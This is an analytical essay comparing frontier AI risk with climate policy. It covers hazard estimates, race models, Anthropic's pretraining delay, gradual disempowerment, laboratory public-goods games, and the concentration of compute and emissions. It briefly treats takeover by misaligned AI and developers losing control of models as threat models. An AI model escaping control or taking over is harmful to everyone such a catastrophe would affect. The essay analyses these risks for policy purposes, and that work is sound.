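Estimates of AI risk vary widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) cites the judgment of the AI Futures Project's forecasters that catastrophe is 75% likely if AI develops at full speed. Another forecasting group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. As cumulative hazards, these are about 1.39, 0.29 and 0.05 to 0.11. Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the estimates refer to different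 events and periods. Still, the highest is more than ten times the lowest, whereas the two main ways of counting greenhouse gases differ by about a quarter.

Regulators could limit something easier to measure than hazard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare across developers and misses progress made after the initial training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover think such limits would help, but less than other ways of slowing development. They add that developers could game the measure, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Even a reliable measure of capability would leave out how carefully a developer handles its models, which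 also affects the hazard.

Emitting less CO2 reduces warming, but it is uncertain whether slower AI development reduces the hazard. Gan separates the danger of using a capable model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each step up in capability. Safety research reduces both. Slowing down gives that research more time before each step, but it also exposes the world to each level of capability for longer. Gan calculates that if safety research taught developers nothing, slowing down would increase the total hazard.

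Finally, adding the hazards assumes that developers' failures are independent, but they may be correlated. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects other companies to adopt good safety techniques once someone publishes them. If so, they could also copy a technique with a hidden flaw. In an extreme case, anything that defeats a careful developer's precautions would also defeat those of every less careful one. The total hazard in the example would then be the largest of the five, 0.02, instead of their sum. Halving the first developer's hazard would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, while eliminating the other four hazards would not reduce it at all. For given individual hazards, correlation makes a catastrophe less likely, but it also gives the most dangerous developer more control over the outcome. The actual degree of correlation is probably somewhere between independence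 and this extreme, but nobody knows where.

### Carbon leakage and AI races

Emission cuts lose some of their effect because other countries respond to them. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the increase in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. Some factories move to places with looser rules, and coal and oil become cheaper for everyone else when one country buys less of them. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 modelling studies in 2014 and found that estimates typically ran from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. The average fell to 6% when importers had to pay for the carbon in their goods, as the European Union now requires for steel, cement and a few other products. These figures come from fairly old models rather than measurements. At 14%, a country that cuts 10 million tonnes still reduces the world's emissions by 8.6 million.

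AI developers respond to one another partly because they compete to be first. Gan models three developers during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A developer that does more of this research gets there sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it adds to a hazard that threatens all three. Gan adds up the hazards as in the example above.

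When each developer devotes half of its computing power to this research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%, the AI Futures Project's figure. If the developers instead adopted a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would devote 0.06% of their computing power to the research, the takeoff would last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

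The difference has two causes, free riding and the contest for the prize, and only free riding has a close parallel in climate policy. Under the common rule, developers accept another month of delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.0025, which makes up for receiving their profits later. A racing developer accepts the delay only for a reduction of at least 0.083. Free riding, in which each developer ignores the danger to the other two, accounts for 0.005 of the difference, and the contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 0.075.

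The contest's share is large partly because Gan sets the contest's strength so that developers will choose to spend half of their computing power on capability research. The share also depends on whether the contest or the free riding is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the 75% and 6% probabilities, but removing it second closes only 39%. Starting from a 25% probability of catastrophe, the figures are 69% and 20%. Competition matters in all of these cases, but the model cannot establish how much it matters in reality.

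Gan also calculates what happens if one developer adopts the 0.06% share alone. The other two slow down from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. The reduction is small because each developer's hazard is large, so two unrestrained developers are dangerous enough to cause the catastrophe by themselves. Leakage doesn't explain the shortfall, since the rivals slow down too. If they had stayed at 50%, the probability would have been about 61%, a fifth of the common rule's reduction.

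| Who limits research to 0.06% | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One developer, if rivals did not respond | 50% | about 61% |
| One developer, with rivals responding | 35% | 57% |
| All three | – | 6% |

With different assumptions, rivals could speed up. One developer's restraint improves the others' odds of winning, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe but can also make an extra month's lead more valuable. In Gan's model, rivals respond to slight restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each developer would keep without winning it, and by speeding up if the prize is small. With three developers, the threshold is a prize worth three times what each would keep, and Gan's main example falls exactly on it. It is therefore unclear whether rivals would slow down or speed up, whereas carbon leakage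 usually offsets a modest part of the original cut.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may slow down if it can count on the other to do the same. A firm in the model has more to gain from racing if it can hide its progress, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

People disagree about which behaviour a company's rivals will copy. Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices spread through competition for staff. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a certain practice, those companies become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and so induces others to race. *Against racing to AGI*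 (2025) likewise argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Both effects could be real, because a practice that attracts good staff at little cost is easy to copy, while a slowdown means giving up some of the lead that companies are competing for. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation the company wants.

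How much a cautious developer gives up depends on the advantage of being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expected competition to weaken safety mainly where that advantage is substantial, and noted that companies that enter a market later can benefit from the leader's research. In an experiment simulating an idealised AI race, people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). A developer that slows down may therefore ease the pressure on its rivals while increasing the pressure on itself. But each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, so the experiment does not show how people behave when one player's failure would ruin everyone.

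### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

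The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the project's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic continues its other research during the delay. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) explains that postponing training creates an "algorithmic overhang", in which better methods accumulate in the meantime. A training run that starts six weeks late can use six more weeks of research, so the company can make up much of the lost time itself, whatever its rivals do.

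The size of the effect also depends on how AI research speeds up. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's model as assuming that computing power grows on a fixed path and that AI systems rapidly get better at judging which research is worth doing. In a variant where one hard-to-measure part of that judgment improves more slowly, AI that surpasses top experts arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. Changing one assumption moves the date by twenty months, so a forecast precise to a day or two should not inspire much confidence. The more robust conclusion is that delaying one stage of the work while the rest continues sets back the whole by far less than the length of that delay.

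A rule that makes researchers wait before using each new model slows the research itself. It has more effect than postponing a single training run because the wait applies again with each model and its effects compound. Anthropic has also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout a takeoff, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the project's model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

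However, if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the model better aligned and harder to steal, the model could be less hazardous even if it arrives almost as soon as it otherwise would. The estimate suggests only that one company can gain very little time for everyone else. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need international coordination. Such an agreement would depend above all on those two countries, whereas a climate treaty gains something from every additional party.

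### Tipping points and gradual harm

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because climate change can be abrupt and AI can do harm gradually. In a 2022 review of climate tipping points, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues identified 16 parts of the climate system that could pass a threshold beyond which change sustains itself. Their best estimate of the threshold for both the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets was 1.5°C of warming, although the true thresholds could be considerably lower or higher. Once an ice sheet passes its threshold, later emissions cuts may not save it.

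When the location of a climate threshold is uncertain, each extra tonne of emissions raises the chance of crossing it. Suppose scientists knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 1°C and 3°C, with every value equally likely. Each extra 0.1°C of warming within that range would add 5 percentage points to the chance of crossing it. Emissions would therefore add to the risk, much as separate hazards do, even though the eventual change would be abrupt. So abruptness alone does not distinguish AI risks from climate risks.

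Crossing a climate threshold still differs in two ways from an AI catastrophe of the kind in the hazard example. Nearly every country contributes to the climate risk, while the AI catastrophe comes from a few developers. Losing an ice sheet would be terrible, but the melting would take centuries or longer, which would give people time to adapt, and the rest of the climate would still be worth protecting. The AI catastrophe may leave nobody able to respond.

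AI could also cause a catastrophe slowly. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable system, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms, including manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, erode society's ability to cope until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a route that needs no final shock. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces that work, institutions need the public less and people have less influence over them. Grey and Segerie also describe systemic harms, such as mass unemployment and the loss of reliable information, that can occur without any single AI system misbehaving.

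If accumulative risk dominates, several earlier conclusions change. A country without a frontier developer can now affect the risk, because its government, companies and citizens decide how to use AI and how far to depend on it. Partial success is worth more, since a country that keeps its courts, media and elections working benefits even if its neighbour fails to do so. There is also time to correct mistakes, which makes pledge and review more promising.

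Climate-style shares would still be an imperfect fit. Lost trust and lost jobs have no common unit, and much of the harm is local. Better protection for Nigerian elections does little for Norwegian ones, whereas a tonne of CO2 emitted in Lagos also warms Norway. Countries therefore have more reason to act for their own sake and less need for a treaty that divides the burden. The main exception is economic competition. A country that limits how far AI can replace people may lose business to countries that do not, as a country with strict climate rules may lose factories.

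The original hazards remain even if other AI risks accumulate gradually. Many countries could reduce the gradual harms through work on jobs, information and institutions, but this would not stop a frontier developer from losing control of a model next year. If both kinds of risk are substantial, countries can share the work of reducing the gradual harms, while the few frontier developers and their governments remain responsible for most of the sudden risk. Kasirzadeh argues that gradual erosion leaves society less able to withstand a sudden shock. If so, countries that build no frontier models could still affect how much damage a failure elsewhere does to them.

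## Laboratory games on sums, thresholds and pledges

Economists have tested many of these predictions by having people play simple games for money. The games omit most of what is distinctive about AI development, but they show whether people free ride, coordinate and keep promises as predicted.

### Comparing the three rules

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared summation, weakest-link and best-shot goods. They wanted to explain why people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts, and suspected one reason was that the level of many public goods is not the sum of individual contributions. They expected free riding to be least common with a weakest-link good and most common with a best-shot good.

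When players moved in turn, their behaviour strongly confirmed this ranking. When they made sealed bids, without seeing each other's choices, they came only part of the way to the predicted outcomes. Taking turns removes the need to guess what the other player will do. A sealed bidder in a weakest-link game may waste money by contributing more than the other player, and sealed bidders in a best-shot game may both pay or both wait for the other to pay. An AI developer that cannot see how careful its rivals are being is in the same position as a sealed bidder.

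Weakest-link games are much harder for large groups than for small ones. In a 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, most pairs who played together repeatedly settled on the highest contribution, while groups of 14 to 16 people soon fell to the lowest.

Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, examine more closely how sums and best shots differ. In their experiment, 126 students at the University of Wisconsin played 14 rounds in changing pairs, buying units of a public good at 10 cents each. Acting alone, one player in each pair would want nine units and the other eight. Theory predicted that one would buy all the units and earn 35 cents, while the other would buy none and earn $1.14 or more.

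In the last five rounds of the best-shot game, 61% of pairs ended exactly as predicted. When contributions added up, only 17% did so if players took turns and 1% if they chose simultaneously. Pairs whose contributions add up can split the cost, which is fairer and leaves the disadvantaged player better off. In a best-shot game, splitting the cost wastes the smaller contribution. A sense of fairness can therefore support burden-sharing for a summation good such as emission cuts, but it does much less for a best-shot good.

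Fairness affected how the pairs split the cost more than it affected how much they bought. Average provision in the last five rounds was about seven units in all three games, far below the 17 that would have maximised each pair's joint earnings.

Varian's prediction that a first mover can exploit its position when contributions are added together also has experimental support. In the two-person experiment in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, total contributions were lower when people took turns than when they chose simultaneously. But some second movers punished a stingy first mover by giving less than would have served their own interests, which gave first movers a reason to be more generous.

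### Missing a target

In a collective-risk game, players try to reach a fixed target and may lose their money if they fall short. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced it in 2008 to represent dangerous climate change. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes six players who each start with €40 and give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collects €120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, they lose it with a probability they know from the start.

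Five of ten groups reached the target when the probability of loss was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none of ten when it was 10%. A player who pays an equal share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If the group gives nothing, each player keeps an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Gambling therefore made financial sense at the 10% risk, but half the groups facing a 90% risk failed even though their members stood to keep more by cooperating.

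Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added inequality and pledges to the game. Their 240 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of six with a 50% risk of loss. A computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds. In equal groups, it took €6 from each player. In unequal groups, it took €12 from three players and nothing from the others, which left three "poor" players with €28 and three "rich" players with €40. Some groups could also make non-binding pledges, twice during the game, about how much they intended to give.

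| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The equal groups without pledges did better than Milinski's groups at the same risk, probably because each player had already paid €6. With €34 left, giving nothing more was worth an average of €17, while completing an equal share left €20 for certain. The effects of inequality and pledges are less certain than they appear in the table, because each figure comes from only ten groups. Even the rise from two successes to six is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

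Rich players in the successful unequal groups also gave more early on. In the first round that players controlled, they gave an average of €3.17, compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed. By the end, rich and poor in the successful groups had given about the same in total. In the failed groups, the poor had given €18.17 each, including the €12 the computer took, and the rich only €12.83. Afterwards, 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more during the rounds that players controlled, a disagreement familiar from climate negotiations.

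Penalties also help if they are very likely to be imposed. In *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016) ran a similar game with 720 students at Wenzhou University in China. Players started with 20 yuan, the target was 10 yuan per person, and the risk of loss was again 50%. Without fines, contributions averaged 7.6 yuan in pairs, 4.8 in groups of five and 4.0 in groups of ten. When anyone who gave nothing in a round had to pay a 3-yuan fine, the averages rose to 10 or slightly more at every group size. Fines made a clear difference only when players who gave nothing had more than about an 80% chance of being fined.

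Talking may not be enough to change committed free riders' behaviour. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages between players improved results by helping cooperative players persist when their group fell behind, but had no effect on players determined to free ride.

### Uncertain thresholds

Players in these games knew exactly how much they had to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when they do not. Their 400 students in Magdeburg played in groups of ten, and each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05, but each player lost €15 if the group's purchases fell short of a threshold. The threshold was 150 chips in some groups, while in others a computerised wheel chose it after the game from between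 100 and 200. The loss was also uncertain in half the groups, at between €10 and €20. Before buying, players proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Groups did no worse when the size of the loss was uncertain. All ten of those groups succeeded, compared with eight of the ten that knew the exact loss. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player gave far less than promised.

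When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. On average, groups that knew the size of the loss but not the threshold proposed 166 chips, pledged a total of 158 and bought 77. Of the 20 groups in the two sets with an uncertain threshold, 16 were certain to suffer the loss. The other four still had at least an 80% chance of it, and all four suffered it after the wheel was spun.

The players' incentives explain most of the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the last player's 15 chips cost €6, earn back €0.75 and prevent a €15 loss. Everyone wants to contribute as long as the others do, so this is an assurance problem. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also earns €0.05 from the chip. Uncertainty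 therefore turns the assurance problem back into a free-rider problem, because an expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns only €0.20, although it is worth €2 to the group.

The same reasoning gives the amount of uncertainty that cooperation can survive. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of R chips, an extra chip within that range reduces the expected loss by €15/R, while an expensive chip has a net cost of €0.95. Buying it pays only if

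R ≤ 15 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges and ten groups per range.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
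| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to succeed had at least a 30% chance of succeeding. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those of the 2012 experiment and may come from the same groups, so they should not count as a second confirmation. The new evidence, from the three ranges in between, fits the prediction well.

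*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if they are unsure where it is, than when there is no threshold.

### Testing pledge and review

The Paris Agreement relies partly on governments' reluctance to look bad in front of one another. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested whether such pressure works, using 195 students in groups of five. Each player had five cheap chips and 15 expensive ones, at the same prices as before, and stood to lose €20. The loss was certain if the group gave 50 chips or fewer, and became steadily less likely above that until it was impossible at 100. Players chose a group target, pledged individual amounts and then contributed in two stages. Each player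 would earn €24 if everyone gave all their chips and €14.50 if nobody gave any.

In three of the four versions, players also graded one another from 1 to 6, as in German schools. They did so after the pledges, between the two stages of giving, or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

Review raised pledges more reliably than contributions. Targets were significantly higher when players graded one another after the pledges or at the end, and pledges rose somewhat in all three versions, but contributions did not change significantly in any of them. The largest increase in contributions, 19%, came with grading at the end, which could affect players' choices only because they knew it was coming. The average chance of the loss fell from 84% to 62% in that version, which would be a useful improvement, but the statistical evidence for it is borderline. Any effect of review on contributions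 appears to have been indirect. People who set higher targets pledged more, and people who pledged more and expected more of others tended to contribute more.

A few free riders could sharply reduce what a group gave. In the six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer, an average of 1.7 players had given five chips or fewer in the first stage, compared with 0.1 in the 11 groups that gave at least 75. Free riders gave little themselves and led the more cooperative players to cut back in the second stage.

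In *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) also found that pledge and review failed to improve cooperation, although it could act as a safeguard. Starting with an easier task did not help either, and did not build trust. Pledges have worked better when players can reject the whole set of pledges before anyone pays. Someone willing to give only if others do can then make a generous offer without risking being the only one to pay.

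### What recent models add

Two models from 2026 qualify these findings, although they simulate how strategies spread through a population and provide no evidence about real people. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026), which mentions the spread of AI as an example of such a dilemma, lets players pay to find out an uncertain threshold. Groups are more likely to succeed when this information is cheap and less likely to when it is expensive. A player gains from the information only if it changes their decision about whether to contribute, so it is never worth more than the cost of contributing. When buyers share what they learn with their group, cooperation can take hold at lower levels of risk. False information has the opposite effect, and enough of it can bring cooperation close to collapse.

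A 2025 experiment with people by Xu and Stangenberg, cited by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, gives this some support. Groups provided more of a threshold good when players could pay to learn the threshold, and more still when others could see who had paid. The collapse in the 100–200 game is therefore not inevitable if people can study the danger. But Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that research would have to narrow the range of possible thresholds a great deal before it changed behaviour.

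*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a safeguard that works only once enough players adopt it, such as a network for detecting epidemics. A lone adopter pays the running cost and gets no protection, whether the completed safeguard would remove 10% of the risk or all of it. Making the safeguard more effective therefore does not help it get started, although it can help it last once enough players have joined. A few countries can usefully begin cutting emissions on their own, but they would need to assemble a quorum before starting a safeguard of this kind.

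### From students to AI developers

The players were mostly students with similar resources, and the most they could lose was a few tens of euros. Tavoni and colleagues urge caution in applying their results even to climate change. Frontier developers are organisations that answer to investors or governments, and they differ widely in what they can do and what they stand to lose. Their staff may be more careful with a global risk than students are with €40, or less careful if they have persuaded themselves that the danger is small.

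More seriously, none of these games has a prize for coming first. A player who gives less keeps more money but does not get ahead at anyone else's expense. But a company may win customers by moving faster than its rivals, and a state that fears military defeat may care more about its lead than about the total risk. The games therefore probably overstate how readily frontier developers would cooperate. The AI race experiment described earlier has competition but no shared loss, so a closer test would combine the two.

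The players could also see how many chips everyone had given. Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that real climate pledges are harder to compare, since countries express them in different terms. AI safety work can't be counted in chips or any similar unit, so reviewers would find it even harder to tell whether a developer had kept its pledge. Review did little for contributions even when everyone could see them, so it would probably do no better for AI safety without stronger ways of checking.

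The results most likely to carry over to AI safety are those that follow from incentives rather than from the habits of students. Any actor that weighs its own costs and benefits has less reason to contribute when nobody knows how much is enough. For the same reason, non-binding pledges should help developers who want to match one another's precautions more than developers who would rather undercut them. The damage done by a single defector should also carry over, because it results from how contributions are combined. The exact success rates and the willingness of pairs to split costs evenly probably won't carry over. That willingness depends on personal feelings about fairness, which a company's board or a defence ministry may not share.

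Cooperation might not collapse under an uncertain threshold if the potential loss is large enough. With thresholds from 100 to 200, the formula implies that full cooperation could sustain itself if each player stood to lose at least €95 instead of €15. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be far worse for a developer's staff than the cost of almost any precaution, so great uncertainty need not rule out cooperation. However, decision-makers would have to believe that the danger is real and that their own restraint would noticeably reduce it. A company that considers only its finances also can't lose more than its own value, however many people the disaster would harm.

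## Measurements of who emits, who builds frontier AI and how harm occurs

Every player in the laboratory games had something to contribute. How many countries have something to contribute depends on how widely emissions and frontier AI development are spread, and researchers have measured both.

### Who emits carbon dioxide

A few countries produce most of the world's emissions. *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary of the Global Carbon Project's latest figures by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, puts China's share of fossil CO2 at 32%, the United States' at 13% and India's at 8%. Exploring the Problem Space's blog post *Countries with the highest CO2 emissions* calculates from the European Commission's EDGAR database that eleven countries produced 71% of CO2 in 2023. The smallest emitter of the eleven produced less than 2% of the total, so the top ten produced about 70%.

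Much of the rest comes from countries that each emit less than 2% of global CO2. Together they produced 32.8% of CO2 emissions in 2024, slightly more than China's 31.8%, according to The Guardian's *Small-emitting nations account for 32% of global emissions* (2026). The largest emitters' shares are slightly lower when methane and other greenhouse gases are included, as in the EDGAR figures for 2025 in Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026).

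| Emitters | CO2 | All greenhouse gases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 32% (2026) | 29.5% |
| China, United States and India | 53% (2026) | 48.9% |
| Ten largest emitters | about 70% (2023) | – |
| All countries below 2% each | 33% (2024) | – |

The CO2 shares for 2026 cover only fossil fuels. Deforestation and other land-use changes will add about 5 gigatonnes this year, or 12% of all CO2, so the fossil figures understate the shares of countries that clear a lot of forest. International flights and shipping produce another 3% that isn't assigned to any country. EDGAR's estimates can also differ from governments' own inventories. Every figure in the table is for a single year, so the table leaves out past emissions, which matter a lot in arguments about fairness.

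Small emitters are collectively important despite these gaps. At their 2024 share, they would produce about 12.5 of the 38.2 gigatonnes of fossil CO2 that the Global Carbon Project expects in 2026. Even if all the larger emitters stopped emitting tomorrow, the small ones would use up the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C in about twelve years.

Small emitters are nevertheless tempted to think that their own emissions don't matter. *'We're only 1% of emissions'*, by the British think tank Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, lists 27 countries, including Germany, Brazil and Australia, where press articles have mentioned how small the country's share is. Each emits no more than 2% of the world's CO2, but together they emit about a fifth. The European Union emits 6% of fossil CO2, more than any country except China, the United States and India, although no member emits as much as 2%.

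### Who owns and uses AI computing power

Nobody can measure the hazard a developer poses, but the computing power it can use is a rough guide to whether it could build a frontier model. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses customs records to trace where AI chips go. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of the computing power in these chips has gone to the United States, about 10% to China and about 18% to all other countries.

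Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

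The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them to build frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, while Google and Meta own a great deal that their frontier AI teams do not use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power each of five American developers uses. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used 6.1 million, about 30% of the world total of around 20 million estimated in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

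| Holder or user | Share of the world's AI computing power |
|---|---|
| Located in the United States (chips since 2022) | 72% |
| Located in China (chips since 2022) | about 10% |
| Owned by five American companies (end of 2025) | 71% |
| Owned by Google alone (end of 2025) | about 25% |
| Owned by Chinese companies (end of 2025) | just over 5% |
| Used by five American frontier developers (end of 2025) | about 30% |

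These figures are much less certain than the emission shares. If Epoch AI's five estimates of use all erred in the same direction, the developers' combined share could be as low as a fifth or as high as two fifths. The Chinese figures are the weakest. The 5% leaves out smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to about 8%. The 5% also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American export controls generally allow. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own figures for China as a lower bound because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is hidden.

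Other datasets are even less complete. The one behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers. But even large errors would still leave the United States and China far ahead. Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, Poleg finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

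### How many developers are near the frontier

Computing power is an imperfect guide to capability. Chinese companies have a small share of computing power, yet Moonshot AI of Beijing has come close to the best American models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published by 23 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 55 and the best models from OpenAI and Google with 53 each.

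A looser definition raises the count of frontier developers. Meta and SpaceXAI have computing power on a similar scale, which makes six. Including developers whose models are six to eight months behind would add at least Amazon and the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in November 2025 that more Chinese companies were reaching the front rank of models with freely available weights. A reasonable count is therefore between four and about ten.

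A count based on public leaderboards could miss a secret government project or a model that a company has kept to itself. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies now produce more than 90% of notable models and increasingly withhold details of how they made the most capable ones. A secret government project would still need chips, and a large enough purchase might show up in trade records.

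All eight of these developers are American or Chinese, counting Google DeepMind as American because its parent company is, although its headquarters are in London. The other 190 or so countries therefore have no frontier hazard of their own to reduce. This differs in kind from the concentration of emissions, where the top three emitters produce about half of the world's CO2 and the other countries can eliminate the rest.

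A few countries without frontier developers can influence those that have them. The AI Index reports that a single chip foundry in Taiwan makes almost all of the leading AI chips, so Taiwan could do more to slow frontier development than most of the world's governments combined. Malaysia's customs service may matter too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. These countries' influence comes from their positions in the supply chain, so a rule that set contributions by wealth or population would not identify them.

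### How fast the frontier spreads

The small number of developers might be temporary. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and these lag behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag in days by finding, for each open-weight model, the first publicly available closed model to have reached its score on an index of general ability.

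Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so it is smallest on release day. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Most earlier flagship releases were also two to six months behind when they came out, including Llama 3.1 at 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 at 130 and Kimi K3 at 95.

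Raschka's method counts only public models. A developer that tests a model privately for three months before releasing it has been ahead for three months longer than the method shows. For the most dangerous capabilities, the relevant date is when private testing began.

Other estimates of the lag range from three to ten months. Epoch AI found an average of three months on its index, and a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found a lag of about eight months. The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions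 they have seen, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

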